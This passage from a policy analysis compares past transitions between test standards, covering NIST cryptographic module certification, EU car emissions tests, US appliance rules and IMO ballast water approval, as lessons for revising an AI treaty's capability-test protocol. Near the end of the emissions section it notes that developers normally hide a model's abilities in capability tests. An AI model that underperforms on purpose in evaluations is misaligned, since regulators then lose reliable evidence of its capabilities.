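*FIPS 140-3 Transition Extended by CMVP* (Paley, 2021) reported the extension to April 2022 in June 2021, less than four months before the original cut-off. NIST did not move the 2026 date to match, so a certificate it issued under the old standard in March 2023, after a year in the queue, lasted only three and a half years instead of the usual five.

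After April 2022, vendors could still update an old certificate if the update did not change its sunset date. For example, they could add an operating system to the module's list of tested operating systems. NIST insisted on an unchanged date because of its experience with an earlier rule, which counted a certificate's age from the latest update and so let a minor amendment make an old test look recent. Under a policy in NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*, such updates stopped resetting the date in February 2017.

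### What "historical" means

When a FIPS 140-2 certificate lapses, NIST moves it to the Historical List. This status lies between valid and void.

| Status | New systems | Systems already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Agencies may buy the module | Agencies may use it |
| Historical | Agencies should not buy it | Agencies may keep using it, and buy more copies, if they accept the risk |
| Revoked | Agencies may not use it | Agencies must stop using it |

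The agency that uses the module makes the risk decision. NIST tells agencies to base it on "their own assessment of where and how it is used". This makes sense because NIST does not know how sensitive the data protected by a given module is. But an agency usually cannot test a module's security itself, and the Historical List contains little information about what might be wrong with it.

A certificate can become historical because it has reached its fifth anniversary, because the standard behind it has been replaced, or because the module contains a method NIST no longer approves. NIST moved modules for the third reason in 2016, when the method was an old type of random number generator (the list was then called the Legacy List), and, according to its *Archived Notices*, at the end of 2017, when it was an old way of encrypting keys. Agencies get the same general instruction for these modules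 as for one that passed FIPS 140-2 in 2023, although these have an identified shortcoming and the 2023 module may have none.

NIST was more lenient in the previous transition. When FIPS 140-2 replaced FIPS 140-1 in 2001, old certificates remained fully recognised, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* confirms that agencies could keep buying FIPS 140-1 modules after the transition period ended in May 2002. NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-1 certificates to the Historical List almost 15 years later, in February 2017.

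### How agencies handled an earlier batch

The best evidence of how the status works in practice comes from July 2022, when NIST moved many modules to the Historical List because of new rules on how two parties agree on a secret key. Cloud companies serving the government were using some of these modules. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, published instructions for them in December, almost six months later, in *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022).

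A cloud company had to do one of three things for each module:

- If a replacement was already in testing, it recorded the old module as a "vendor dependency" in its list of open security issues.
- If a replacement was still in development, it first had to check for known exploits. If there were none, it recorded a vendor dependency and sent the government official responsible for the system a replacement plan to approve. If there was one, it recorded an open risk and was to "consider moving" to another module.
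- If nobody planned a replacement, it had to write a plan for switching to another module and get that approved.

A company seeking its first approval faced stricter rules. If no replacement was coming, it had to redesign its service around another module.

These rules kept services running and left a named official accountable for each plan. They also made the risk decision mostly record-keeping. In the first case, the company did not have to look for exploits, and it could keep using the module even if it knew of one. FedRAMP set no common deadline for the replacements.

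The status puts pressure on vendors, who lose new federal sales, but does less to reduce the risk in systems already in use. It puts no pressure on a vendor that has stopped selling the product. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty on AI capabilities. If the model that scored 31 and then 46 became "historical", its developer could not sign new customers, but existing customers could keep using it, including any who meant to misuse it. A company that keeps a dangerous model also puts outsiders at risk, whereas an agency that keeps an old module mostly risks data in its own care. The status would suit a model whose finding has merely expired much better than a model that has failed a re-test.

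### Validation times and interim certificates

NIST warned in its transition notice that the queue was growing because the same staff had to review reports under the old standard and prepare for the new one. By February 2023 it had acknowledged a "significant backlog".

Gervis (2025) reports in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* that NIST issued the first FIPS 140-3 certificate only in 2023. Vendors who began after April 2022 therefore had to commit to a process that had not yet produced a certificate. Gervis cites NIST data showing that NIST's part of the work took an average of 542 days under the new standard, compared with 367 under the old one, and puts the total at two to three years with the laboratory's part included. Gervis runs SafeLogic, which sells a quicker route to a certificate, and so has an interest in making the ordinary route sound slow, but the review times come from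 NIST.

In 2024 NIST introduced interim validation to shorten the queue, on terms set out in a later version of its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. A vendor could choose interim validation if NIST had received the report before 1 January 2024 and the laboratory had fully tested the module, recommended it and signed a checklist. NIST staff then checked only that the submission was complete. The certificate was labelled as interim and lasted two years instead of five. To get the other three years, the vendor had to make a further submission for review.

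NIST had apparently planned to make interim validation compulsory for some reports. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* describes a notice of 24 May 2024 that made it voluntary, and adds that agencies might not accept interim certificates when buying products. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, attributes "reduced assurance" to the less rigorous review. Some buyers could reasonably have trusted a fully reviewed certificate under the old standard more than an interim one under the new standard.

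By late 2024 the queue had improved enough for NIST to plan a return to normal reviews in 2025. Interim validation probably helped, though it merely postponed some of the work. The last interim submissions were due on 1 December 2024, so many of the two-year certificates would have needed their second review in 2026, as the old standard was ending.

The expiry rule for interim certificates was fairer than the one for FIPS 140-2 certificates. An interim certificate stayed active until NIST finished its review, as long as the vendor sent its follow-up submission before the two years ran out. A vendor replacing a FIPS 140-2 certificate could submit its new report in good time and still see the old certificate lose its active status on 21 September 2026 because NIST had not finished the review.

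### How many modules were ready

Exact figures for the day of the lapse are hard to find, so this comparison uses counts from before and after it. In mid-April 2026, hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, an unofficial copy of NIST's data, listed 1,084 active modules under both standards together. On 3 December, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) counted 854 records under FIPS 140-3, some of which may no longer be active. The number of active modules had therefore fallen by at least a fifth since April.

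Certificate numbers allow a rough estimate for September. NIST issued number 5242 in mid-April and number 5586 in November, which is almost 50 a month. At that pace, it would have issued nearly 120 of the 854 after the lapse, leaving about 740 on the day of the lapse. The same method suggests that between 500 and 600 of the modules active in April had certificates under the old standard. Not every lapsed certificate was a loss to buyers, since vendors often have a newer version of the same module with its own certificate.

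Many other modules were still waiting:

| Date in 2026 | Modules at laboratories | Modules under NIST review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 218 | |
| Mid-April | | 331 |
| 8 June | 233 | |
| 28 and 30 November | 226 | 181 |

The laboratory figures for February and June come from snapshots by the research project sec-certs, the April figure from hackidle, and the November figures from NIST. Hackidle may count differently from NIST, so the fall from 331 to 181 could be smaller than it looks. If the fall is real, NIST was catching up. At almost 50 certificates a month, it would clear 181 modules in about four months, much less than the 542 days Gervis reported a year earlier. But some of those certificates are rebranded copies of existing ones, and these copies need less work.

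Laboratories also contributed to the delay. Of the 172 modules named in NIST's November list, about 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer NIST's comments. More modules were at the laboratories than under review, and a few had been there since March 2024.

### After 21 September 2026

Allison, an engineer at the Linux company CIQ, notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep running after the lapse and only their status changes. Allison expected defence contractors to be affected first, in audits. The Defense Department was due to begin enforcing a stricter level of its cybersecurity rules on 10 November, seven weeks after the lapse, and a historical certificate is weaker evidence that a contractor complies. NIST leaves the risk decision to agencies, but a contractor also has to satisfy an auditor, who may be less flexible.

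Some widely used products missed the date. Nine modules for Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 had been at a laboratory since April 2025 and were still there in late November. Agencies are unlikely to stop buying Windows while they wait, so a rule against buying modules without an active certificate will be hard to apply strictly.

A more worrying shortage is in post-quantum cryptography, which has become more urgent since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some existing methods. Hurst found that only 23 of the 854 records covered either of two new post-quantum algorithms. OpenSSL, a software library used by many other programs, released both algorithms in April 2025 but did not receive its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. Vendors then have to build the certified version into their own products.

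For those 19 months, an agency that needed a certified module could not count the newer OpenSSL as protection, but it could keep an older, historical module in an existing system. The slow test therefore favoured the older technology. The same could happen under an AI treaty if developers had to wait a year for a finding on a safer model while customers kept using its predecessor.

### Whether seven years was the right length

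The seven-year grace period was nominally long enough, but vendors could usefully start during only three of those years. NIST did not accept FIPS 140-3 reports until a year after the standard took effect, and a vendor facing a three-year process had to begin by September 2023 to finish in time. For most of those three years, the new process had not yet produced a certificate.

Vendors also had little reason to seek FIPS 140-3 certificates early. NIST advised agencies to choose among all active modules, under either standard, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate gave no advantage in a sale until the older certificates were close to lapsing. The advice was sensible while few FIPS 140-3 modules existed, but it let a vendor whose module had passed the old standard in 2022 put off the expense of retesting for two years and then join the queue with everyone else.

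Seven years was arguably too long, since agencies went on buying products that had passed only an outdated test. For most modules this probably did little harm, because the technical requirements had hardly changed. NIST dealt with outdated algorithms separately, by moving the affected modules to the Historical List without waiting for 2026. Even that was slow, since the key-agreement rules behind the July 2022 batch dated from April 2018.

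A longer transition period would not have solved the problem either. With the same incentives and number of reviewers, vendors would probably have waited longer and formed the same queue later. NIST could have used the seven years better by finishing its procedures and hiring reviewers before the period began. It could also have let any vendor that submitted a complete report by a fixed date keep its old certificate until NIST had reviewed the report. That rule would need a limit on how long vendors may take to answer NIST's comments. Otherwise, a vendor could easily extend an old certificate by submitting a weak report on the last day.

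## The change of emissions test for European cars

When the European Union replaced its laboratory test for car emissions in September 2017, manufacturers had one year to re-test every design they wanted to keep selling. NIST had given vendors seven years and still ended up with a queue. The EU also had a problem that NIST did not, because the new test gave higher readings for the same car, while the legal targets for carbon dioxide (CO2) were based on the old one.

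The old test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020) reports that new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in this test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017, as manufacturers optimised cars for the test and exploited its loose rules. The European Commission (2017) also found that cars, especially diesels, emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the test. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which replaced the NEDC, is also a laboratory test but is more realistic.

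### New designs first, then every new car

EU authorities approve a type of car, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car of that type. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017) made WLTP compulsory for new types first and for all new cars a year later. The same steps applied to larger vans one year later. The last row for vans comes from a copy of the van rules on Lexaris, a legal database.

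| Stage | Cars | Larger vans |
|---|---|---|
| New types need a WLTP result | 1 September 2017 | 1 September 2018 |
| All newly registered vehicles need one | 1 September 2018 | 1 September 2019 |
| Last unsold stock with only an NEDC result | 31 August 2019 | 28 February 2021 |

On 1 September 2018, certificates based on the old test stopped being valid for new cars, and national authorities had to prohibit the registration of cars without a WLTP result. Directive 2007/46/EC allowed an exception for unsold stock, which each country could limit to 10% of the previous year's registrations of the types concerned, or to cars whose certificates had been valid for at least three months.

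A rule that covers only new types exempts an old design for as long as the manufacturer keeps making it, which can be many years. Article 111 of the AI Act takes this approach to most high-risk systems. A rule based on the date of sale also covers old designs, because the manufacturer needs a new result for each car it registers after a set date. But if the EU had started with that rule, every design in production would have needed a WLTP test by the same day. Starting with new types gave laboratories a year to learn the procedure on designs that needed a test anyway.

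The drawback was that, for a year, two cars in the same showroom could have figures from different tests. In the preliminary 2018 data that Dornoff and colleagues analysed, 71% of newly registered cars had only an NEDC value and 26% had both NEDC and WLTP values.

Cars already on the road needed no re-test, since the prohibition covers only new vehicles. For another five years, manufacturers seeking new approvals could also use emissions tests they had completed under the old rules by 1 September 2017 as evidence on two narrower matters, on-board diagnostics and the durability of pollution controls.

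In an AI treaty, a set of weights would correspond to a type of car. A developer that hosts its model sells access to it every day, so a date-of-sale rule would bring an old model under the new protocol. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are more like cars already on the road. The EU could leave those cars alone because each adds only a little to total emissions and eventually wears out. But a downloaded model does not wear out, and one copy may be enough to do serious harm.

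### Converting new results into old ones

The EU's CO2 targets apply to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer registers in a year, with an adjustment for their weight. The fleet-wide target for 2020 was 95 grams per kilometre (g/km), measured by NEDC. In the 2018 data, WLTP values were about 21% higher than NEDC values for the same cars. A manufacturer exactly on target under NEDC would have recorded about 115 g/km under WLTP and owed penalties for the same cars.

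The EU kept its emissions target on the old NEDC scale until the end of 2020 and converted each new WLTP result back to it. The European Commission's *CO2MPAS* describes the simulation tool for this, which calculates a car's NEDC emissions from its WLTP test. Running both tests on every type of car would have doubled the work and let manufacturers tune cars for the old test again. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, argued that a simulation would leave less room for such tuning.

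Each car type still on sale had to go through the new test, and the conversion tool only saved manufacturers from repeating the old one. Estimating an AI model's version 2 score from its version 1 score would mean converting in the opposite direction, from old to new, which is harder because the old result contains less information.

### How CO2MPAS works

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) lists more than 60 inputs to the simulation tool for each car. They include gear ratios, tyre size, battery capacity, CO2 emissions in each of the WLTP test's four speed phases, and second-by-second records of speed and engine temperature. The tool builds a model of the car, calibrates it until it reproduces the measured WLTP emissions, and then uses it to simulate the NEDC test.

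It also has to recreate the old test's easier conditions. An invented car has a test mass of 1,550 kg under WLTP and 1,400 kg under NEDC, and a permitted tyre pressure of 2.3 to 2.9 bar. The constant part of its driving resistance is 120 newtons under WLTP, which the regulation adjusts in the five steps shown here.

| Adjustment | Calculation | Resistance left |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter test mass | 120 × 1,400/1,550 | 108.4 N |
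| Average tyre pressure instead of the lowest | × (2.6/2.3)^−0.4 | 103.2 N |
| Two rotating wheels instead of four | × 1.015/1.03 | 101.7 N |
| Tyre tread worn by a further 2 mm | − 2 × 0.1 × 1,400 × 9.81/1,000 | 99.0 N |
| Different warm-up before the test | − 6 | 93.0 N |

The same car therefore faces about 22% less of this resistance in the old test. None of the differences depends on guesswork about the engine. This is one reason conversion was more feasible for cars than for AI models, because nobody can list known corrections that turn a model's score with one scaffold into its score with another.

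The Commission also had to decide which of the old test's flaws to simulate. Under NEDC, manufacturers could fully charge the battery beforehand, so the engine used less fuel to generate electricity. WLTP closed this loophole, but the conversion rules assume a battery at least 99% full. Dornoff and colleagues object that this gives full credit for a way of gaming the test. However, the 95 g/km target was set when manufacturers could use that trick, so removing it from the conversion would have tightened the target. An AI regulator that converts scores back to an old scale would likewise preserve the old protocol's small token budget, and any abilities hidden by that budget would stay hidden.

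### Accuracy and physical checks

Researchers developed the tool from tests of 20 cars, then calibrated and validated it on another 48. *CO2MPAS validation* (Valverde, Fontaras and colleagues, 2016) describes checks of its predictions against physical NEDC tests of 40 real cars and about 3,550 simulated cases. The law's 4% margin, which regulators originally meant to cover the tool's uncertainty, is the clearest guide to the accuracy they expected. Repeated physical NEDC tests of CO2 agree to within about 1%, so regulators expected the conversion to be much less exact than a measurement, but still accurate enough for an average over thousands of cars.

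A single multiplier would have been much less accurate for individual cars, as it is for AI scores. *A simulation-based methodology for quantifying European passenger car fleet CO2 emissions* (Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues, 2017) reports an average ratio of about 1.2 between the two tests in simulations of the European fleet. But a car at 100 g/km under NEDC emitted 29 g/km more under the new test, while the two tests gave similar results for cars at around 250 g/km. Multiplying by 1.2 would put the first car 9 g/km too low and the second about 50 g/km too high. In the 2018 registrations, the average ratio also varied by manufacturer, from 1.15 for Hyundai to 1.24 for Nissan.

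Manufacturers declared an NEDC value for each family of similar cars, and that value stood if the simulated one was no more than 4% higher. Physical NEDC tests remained necessary in four situations:

- The car was a hybrid, which was too complex for the tool.
- The simulated value exceeded the declared one by more than 4%, and the manufacturer would not accept the simulated value. It could then ask for a physical test, with up to two repeats.
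- The family came up in a random draw. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1231* (2017) set this at 10 numbers out of 99.
- The approval authority had good reason to think the declared value was too low.

The random tests mattered because a bad result for one family penalised the manufacturer's whole fleet. If a measured value was more than 4% above the declared one, the Commission raised the manufacturer's fleet average by the mean deviation across all its randomly tested families, weighted by registrations. Suppose it had tested two families, one 6% too high with 100,000 registrations and one 1% too high with 300,000. The weighted deviation is 2.25%, so a fleet average of 94 g/km becomes 96.1, which is above a target of 95. An AI regulator that converts most scores and re-tests one model in ten could similarly demand a wider margin from a developer's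 other models when one conversion proves badly wrong.

The tool also changed. The Commission could release a new version each September, and the previous version could still be used for up to two months. Values from earlier versions stayed valid, even if the Commission replaced one because of a serious malfunction. METR, by contrast, recalculated all its current scores when it found a mistake in its curve fitting. Stable values are more useful to manufacturers planning a fleet, but the EU's rule leaves known errors in the record.

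### How manufacturers could gain from the baseline

The law in EUR-Lex (2025) switches the targets to WLTP from 1 January 2021. The EU could not simply keep the number 95, so it derived each manufacturer's new target from the cars that company registered in 2020:

new target = average WLTP value × (old target / average NEDC value)

This formula preserves each manufacturer's distance from its target, as long as both averages are reported honestly. But it also rewards a manufacturer for declaring high WLTP values and low NEDC values in 2020. High WLTP values did a manufacturer little harm that year, because only NEDC values counted towards the target. Low NEDC values also helped it meet that target. In the following invented example, the old target is 95 g/km.

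| Values declared in 2020 | WLTP average | NEDC average | Target for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 120.0 | 100 | 114.0 |
| WLTP 4.5% too high | 125.4 | 100 | 119.1 |
| WLTP 4.5% too high and NEDC 4% too low | 125.4 | 96 | 124.1 |

In the last row, the manufacturer has gained 10 g/km without improving any of its cars. From 2021 it can declare accurate WLTP values again and compare them with the inflated target.

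According to Dornoff and colleagues, a Commission study in July 2018 found that declared WLTP values were on average about 4.5% above measured ones, and in one case 13%. The rules required only that the measured value be below the declared one, because nobody had expected manufacturers to exaggerate their emissions. The 4% margin let manufacturers understate NEDC values. A manufacturer that had tested its cars privately knew their true emissions and could declare a lower figure at almost no risk, since exceeding the margin only led to a physical test with the same margin.

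Some companies also manipulated the measurement. The Commission found two cars that had started the WLTP test with a discharged battery and the start-stop system switched off, and had run at higher engine speeds than the rules were meant to allow. It estimated that this raised their results by about 5%. In December 2018 it required manufacturers to use the same fuel-saving devices and gear-change strategy in both tests, and to report measured values as well as declared ones.

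The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, because the formula was already law. From 2025 the baseline is an average of measured WLTP values across the whole market. A company with a tenth of the market that inflates its own values therefore gets only about a tenth of the benefit, and its competitors get the rest.

Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, calculated the new baseline from 11.4 million cars. The old target of 95 g/km became 110.1 g/km under WLTP, and the 15% cut due in 2025 lowered it to 93.6 g/km. The 2025 target is therefore 15% stricter, although it looks almost unchanged from the 2020 figure of 95. Multiplying 95 by the ratio of 1.21 from the 2018 data would have given a 2025 target of 97.7 g/km, about 4 g/km looser.

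The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1623* (2023) set the 2025 targets only in August 2023, almost six years after WLTP began. The decision used 2021 car data, in which 62 of the 93 manufacturers that received provisional results reported errors.

An AI treaty that restated its limit in this way would create a similar incentive. If evaluators re-tested a few models near the old limit and used their scores to set the new one, the developers would want those models to score as high as possible. Developers normally have reason to hide a model's ability in a capability test, but here they would offer their best scaffolds. Evaluators should therefore choose the reference models themselves and apply the same elicitation to them as to every other model.

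### Tolerance instead of extra time

For nitrogen oxides, the EU added a test on public roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car. It did not let manufacturers keep their old results until a fixed date. It applied the new test and temporarily allowed emissions above the limit, by a multiple called the conformity factor. Before that came a monitoring phase, in which manufacturers had to run the road tests and record the data but could not fail. For a diesel car, whose limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre, the steps were as follows:

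| New types from | All new cars from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The advantage of a tolerance over a grace period is that the worst products fail immediately. Suppose the treaty's limit stays at 40 and version 2 allows a factor of 1.3 in its first year, then 1.1. The model that scored 46 passes in the first year, when the ceiling is 52, and fails in the second, when it drops to 44. A model that scores 70 fails on the first day. An ordinary grace period would have given both models the same year to comply. But a tolerance does not help with a queue for testing, because evaluators can apply it only after running the new test.

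Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the first factors in court, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect changed the emission limit, which it had no power to do. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022, ruling that the cities were not entitled to bring the case. A treaty body with authority over the test protocol but not the limit could face the same objection, so the treaty should state whether the body may set tolerances.

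### Plug-in hybrids and a change of weighting

A more recent revision, known as Euro 6e-bis, changed the official CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrids without changing how laboratories measure them. A plug-in hybrid has one result for driving with a charged battery and another for driving with an empty one. The official figure combines them:

official CO2 = U × (result with charged battery) + (1 − U) × (result with empty battery)

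U, the utility factor, is the share of driving that regulators assume is done on a charged battery. Owners charged their cars much less than regulators had originally assumed, so the Commission lowered the factor, for new types from January 2025 and for all new cars from January 2026. The official emissions figure for BMW's X1 xDrive25e rises from 45 g/km to 96 g/km as a result. A further reduction in the factor, which the 2023 regulation scheduled to begin in 2027, would raise the figure to 122 g/km.

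An authority that has kept both laboratory results can recalculate the official figure in minutes, much as METR corrected its curve fitting without new runs.

The EU did not raise its fleet targets to offset the change in the utility factor. When WLTP replaced NEDC, it had adjusted the targets to keep them equally strict, but this time it treated the old figures as mistaken and left manufacturers to absorb the increase. Both choices are defensible, because the move to WLTP changed the scale for almost every car, whereas the old utility factor gave plug-in hybrids an undeserved advantage. A manufacturer that had planned its fleet around a 45 g/km hybrid may still see little difference between the two changes, since in both cases the car stayed the same and its emissions figure rose.

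### The American rule for appliances

US law has a general answer for refrigerators, washing machines and other household products. Under the U.S. Code's *Test procedures* (42 U.S.C. 6293), the Secretary of Energy must review each product's test at least every seven years. Subsection (e) then applies whenever a revision would change the measured energy use:

1. The Secretary determines how far the new test would alter the results.
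2. If it would alter them, the Secretary tests a representative sample of products that only just meet the existing limit. Their average under the new test becomes the new limit.
3. Models already in use that met the old limit count as meeting the new one, with no end date. So do later revisions of those models with the same energy use.

Suppose the limit for a refrigerator is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and five models that barely meet it use 540, 550, 560, 570 and 580 under the new test. The new limit is the average, 560, so two of the five now exceed it, although all five complied the day before. Any limit based on an average will leave some of the sample above it, so the statute needs the third step as well as the second.

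The US Department of Energy (DOE) explains that when results under the old and new tests are not comparable, manufacturers cannot use the new test to show compliance until DOE has amended the limit. This keeps regulators from comparing a new measurement with an old limit, as they might with the 46.

The statute is much stricter about what manufacturers tell customers. Starting 180 days after a test changes, any claim about energy use in advertising or on a label must be based on the new test. A company can get up to 180 more days if it shows undue hardship. An old refrigerator can remain legal indefinitely, but its advertised energy use must come from the new test. A treaty could likewise require a developer to publish a version 2 score within six months, even if the old finding still counts.

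The rest of the American rule would raise the treaty's limit automatically. If models that scored just under 40 now average 55, the limit becomes 55, and the model that scored 46 passes. That would be a mistake if the drafters had chosen 40 because of what the score directly measures. Congress could apply one rule to every appliance because a refrigerator that uses somewhat more electricity than anyone realised adds only a modest cost, most of which its owner pays.

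## Ballast water systems approved under older tests

Ballast water is the closest precedent for a test protocol annexed to an AI treaty, because the members of a treaty had to agree on the test, the limit and the penalties, whereas a single legislature could change all three for European car emissions. The treaty's members made the approval test for ballast water equipment stricter but let shipowners keep equipment that had passed only the old test, with no end date.

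A ship without cargo takes on seawater as ballast to stay stable, then pumps it out at the port where it loads cargo. The water carries plankton, larvae and bacteria, and some of these spread in the new port and harm native species. A treatment system removes or kills most of the organisms in the water, typically with filters and either ultraviolet light or chlorine.

The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 limits what a ship may discharge. Each cubic metre must contain fewer than 10 viable organisms of 50 micrometres or more, and each millilitre fewer than 10 viable organisms between 10 and 50 micrometres. The convention sets separate limits for cholera bacteria and two other microbes. The approval test is in a separate document, the G8 guidelines, written by the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Member governments test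 each type of system on land and aboard a ship, and issue a type approval certificate if it passes. If a system approved by one government fails in another country, the two governments must consult each other.

### What the revised test made stricter

The committee replaced the old guidelines in October 2016. Its resolution, IMO's *2016 Guidelines for Approval of Ballast Water Management Systems (G8)* (2016), gives only "experience gained" as grounds for keeping the guidelines under review. Two months earlier, India and six shipping associations had been more direct in *Options to allow vessels to install ballast water management systems* (2016). They welcomed the committee's steps to ensure that systems approved under the revised guidelines "are fit for purpose", which implies that some systems approved under the old guidelines were not.

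The revised test addresses several ways in which a system could pass in a laboratory and then fail at sea:

- **Repeated attempts.** If the treated water exceeds the limit in a valid run, the test ends. A manufacturer cannot keep running the system until it has collected enough good results.
- **Temperature.** The system must work at any temperature unless its maker built it for specific waters.
- **Regrowth.** The design must allow for surviving organisms that reproduce between treatment and discharge.
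- **Operating range.** The manufacturer must identify the water conditions and operating settings that affect the system, and state the values within which it meets the limit. The approving government supervises the checks on those values.

In April 2018 the committee turned the guidelines into a binding code, IMO's *Code for Approval of Ballast Water Management Systems (BWMS Code)* (2018). Governments had previously approved systems "taking into account" the guidelines, but now they must approve them "in accordance with" the Code. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, saw no substantial change in technical content. The Code therefore treats a system approved under the 2016 guidelines as meeting its own requirements. A manufacturer whose system had passed only the older test could get a new approval by submitting just the additional test reports and documents.

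Making the test binding also made it slower to revise. The committee could replace the guidelines by resolution at a single session. But under the amendment in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its seventy-second session*, it has to follow the procedure for amending the Convention's annex to change the Code. The Code took 18 months to come into effect. At the pace of METR's revisions, an AI protocol with the same legal status could be out of date before it applied. A treaty could avoid this by making compliance with the current protocol binding while letting a technical committee revise the protocol.

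### Grandfathering by installation date

The transition took four years from the adoption of the revised guidelines:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2016 | The committee adopts the revised guidelines and encourages governments to use them as soon as possible |
| 28 October 2018 | Last day on which an approval under the old guidelines still qualifies a system for later installation |
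| 13 October 2019 | The BWMS Code takes effect and replaces the 2016 guidelines |
| 28 October 2020 | From this date, a newly installed system needs an approval under the 2016 guidelines or the Code |

Manufacturers had two years to finish approvals under the old test and two more to sell the equipment. The committee also agreed to consider these dates when reviewing whether enough approved technology was available, so it could have responded to a shortage like the one NIST faced with cryptographic modules.

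Equipment already on a ship could stay there without being re-tested. Under IMO's general practice for marine products, an owner does not have to replace a system because its type approval certificate has expired, provided the manufacturer made it while the certificate was valid. A manufacturer that wanted to keep selling a design after October 2020 had to put it through the additional tests. The EU likewise did not require re-testing of cars already on the road.

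A design can therefore fail the revised test while hundreds of identical units remain in lawful use. The committee's transition rule does not connect the design's failure to those units. This would be a serious omission in an AI treaty, because a re-test of one copy of a model's weights is evidence about every other copy. If the version 2 score of 46 came from a developer's application to sell the model to new customers, the regulator would need to apply that score to the copies used by existing customers too.

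### What counted as "installed"

Under both resolutions, a system counts as "installed" on the contractual date of its delivery to the ship, or on the actual delivery date if the contract gives none. The date on which a shipyard fits the system is irrelevant.

Suppose an owner ordered an old-type system for delivery on 20 October 2020, but it arrived in January 2021 and the yard fitted it in April. The system would still count as "installed" in time because the rule used the delivery date in the contract. If the contract had given no delivery date, the January delivery would have been almost three months too late, and the owner would have had to buy a system with a newer approval.

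The definition protected owners from supplier and shipyard delays, which they could not control. It also let them qualify for the old rules by signing a contract, and an inspector cannot tell from the equipment what the contract said. Lloyd's Register advised owners to keep the contract and delivery note on board. A ship's ballast water certificate has a separate "date installed", the date of commissioning, so the same system can have two installation dates several months apart.

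According to MPA's *SC No. 8 of 2019* (2019), a circular from Singapore's port authority, the amended Convention requires any ballast water system installed on or after 28 October 2020 to have approval in accordance with the Code. Read alone, that requirement excludes systems approved under the 2016 guidelines, although the Code accepts them. Port inspections showed that this mismatch had confused the industry, according to a proposal by India and others summarised in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026). In spring 2026, more than five years after the cut-off, the committee approved an interpretation confirming that these systems could remain in place.

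An AI treaty would need an equally exact definition of when a developer "released" a model. It could be when the public first got access, when a customer signed a contract, or when a particular customer received the weights. The contract date would be a poor choice, because a developer expecting a stricter protocol could sign long supply agreements just before it took effect.

### The promise not to penalise owners

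Some owners fitted treatment systems before the Convention came into force on 8 September 2017. Their governments had approved the equipment, but the committee rewrote the approval test after they bought it. In 2015 the committee agreed a roadmap under which these "early movers" would not be penalised. Without that assurance, an owner would have done better to wait for the revised test, and ships would have discharged untreated water for longer.

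Canada, the Marshall Islands, the Republic of Korea and IMarEST, a marine engineering institute, proposed extending this protection to all ships in *Structuring the experience-building phase associated with the BWM Convention* (2016). The committee adopted a broad version in July 2017, in IMO's *The Experience-Building Phase Associated with the BWM Convention* (2017). During the experience-building phase, in which members collect data and review the Convention, a port should not penalise a ship solely because its treated water exceeds the limit. Penalties include warnings as well as detention. The ship has to meet five conditions:

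- A government has approved the treatment system.
- The system was correctly installed.
- The owner has maintained it as the manufacturer instructs.
- The crew has followed the ship's approved ballast water plan.
- The system's own monitoring shows that it is working, or the ship told the port about a defect before discharging any water.

The last condition covers a system whose instruments show normal operation while the water fails. The owner has done everything the rules require and cannot detect the failure without taking biological samples.

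Ports can still act to protect the environment, human health, property and resources, so a port could stop a discharge without punishing the ship. The treaty's regulator would likewise have to separate blame from the need to act when dealing with the model that scored 31 and then 46.

The protection lasts until a package of priority amendments to the Convention comes into force, so any delay in the review extends it. In September 2021, five industry bodies asked for more time in *Proposal to extend the experience-building phase (EBP)* (2021), arguing that the review needed sufficient data. They may well have been right, but the shipowners among their members also benefited from every extra year. If an AI treaty suspended penalties until its members had agreed on a better protocol, developers would have the same reason to prefer a slow review.

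The early movers' protection is legally separate from the experience-building phase and would not automatically end with it. The 2017 resolution provides that the new measures have "no bearing" on other arrangements of this kind.

### Official approval against the discharge limit

Shipowners argued that they had relied on an official finding. This general argument was particularly strong in shipping because a shipowner has to choose from the systems that governments have approved and cannot easily repeat the biological tests. The 2017 resolution recognises the industry's concern about penalties for failures "beyond the control of the shipowner and ship's crew".

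But approval never guaranteed that a ship would meet the discharge limit. Both the 2016 guidelines and the Code state that approval "does not ensure that a given system will work on all ships". Approval is meant to screen out systems that would fail. Meeting the discharge limit is a separate duty that applies "throughout the life of the ship", and the committee did not change the limit's figures when it revised the test. On this view, approval of an old system only gave the owner permission to fit it.

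The two positions concern different decisions, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. An owner's reliance on the approval is a good reason not to fine them or demand a new system merely because the test has changed, but a weak reason to let the ship keep discharging water that is known to exceed the limit. The people who bear the damage relied on the approval too, and they had no say in which system the owner bought.

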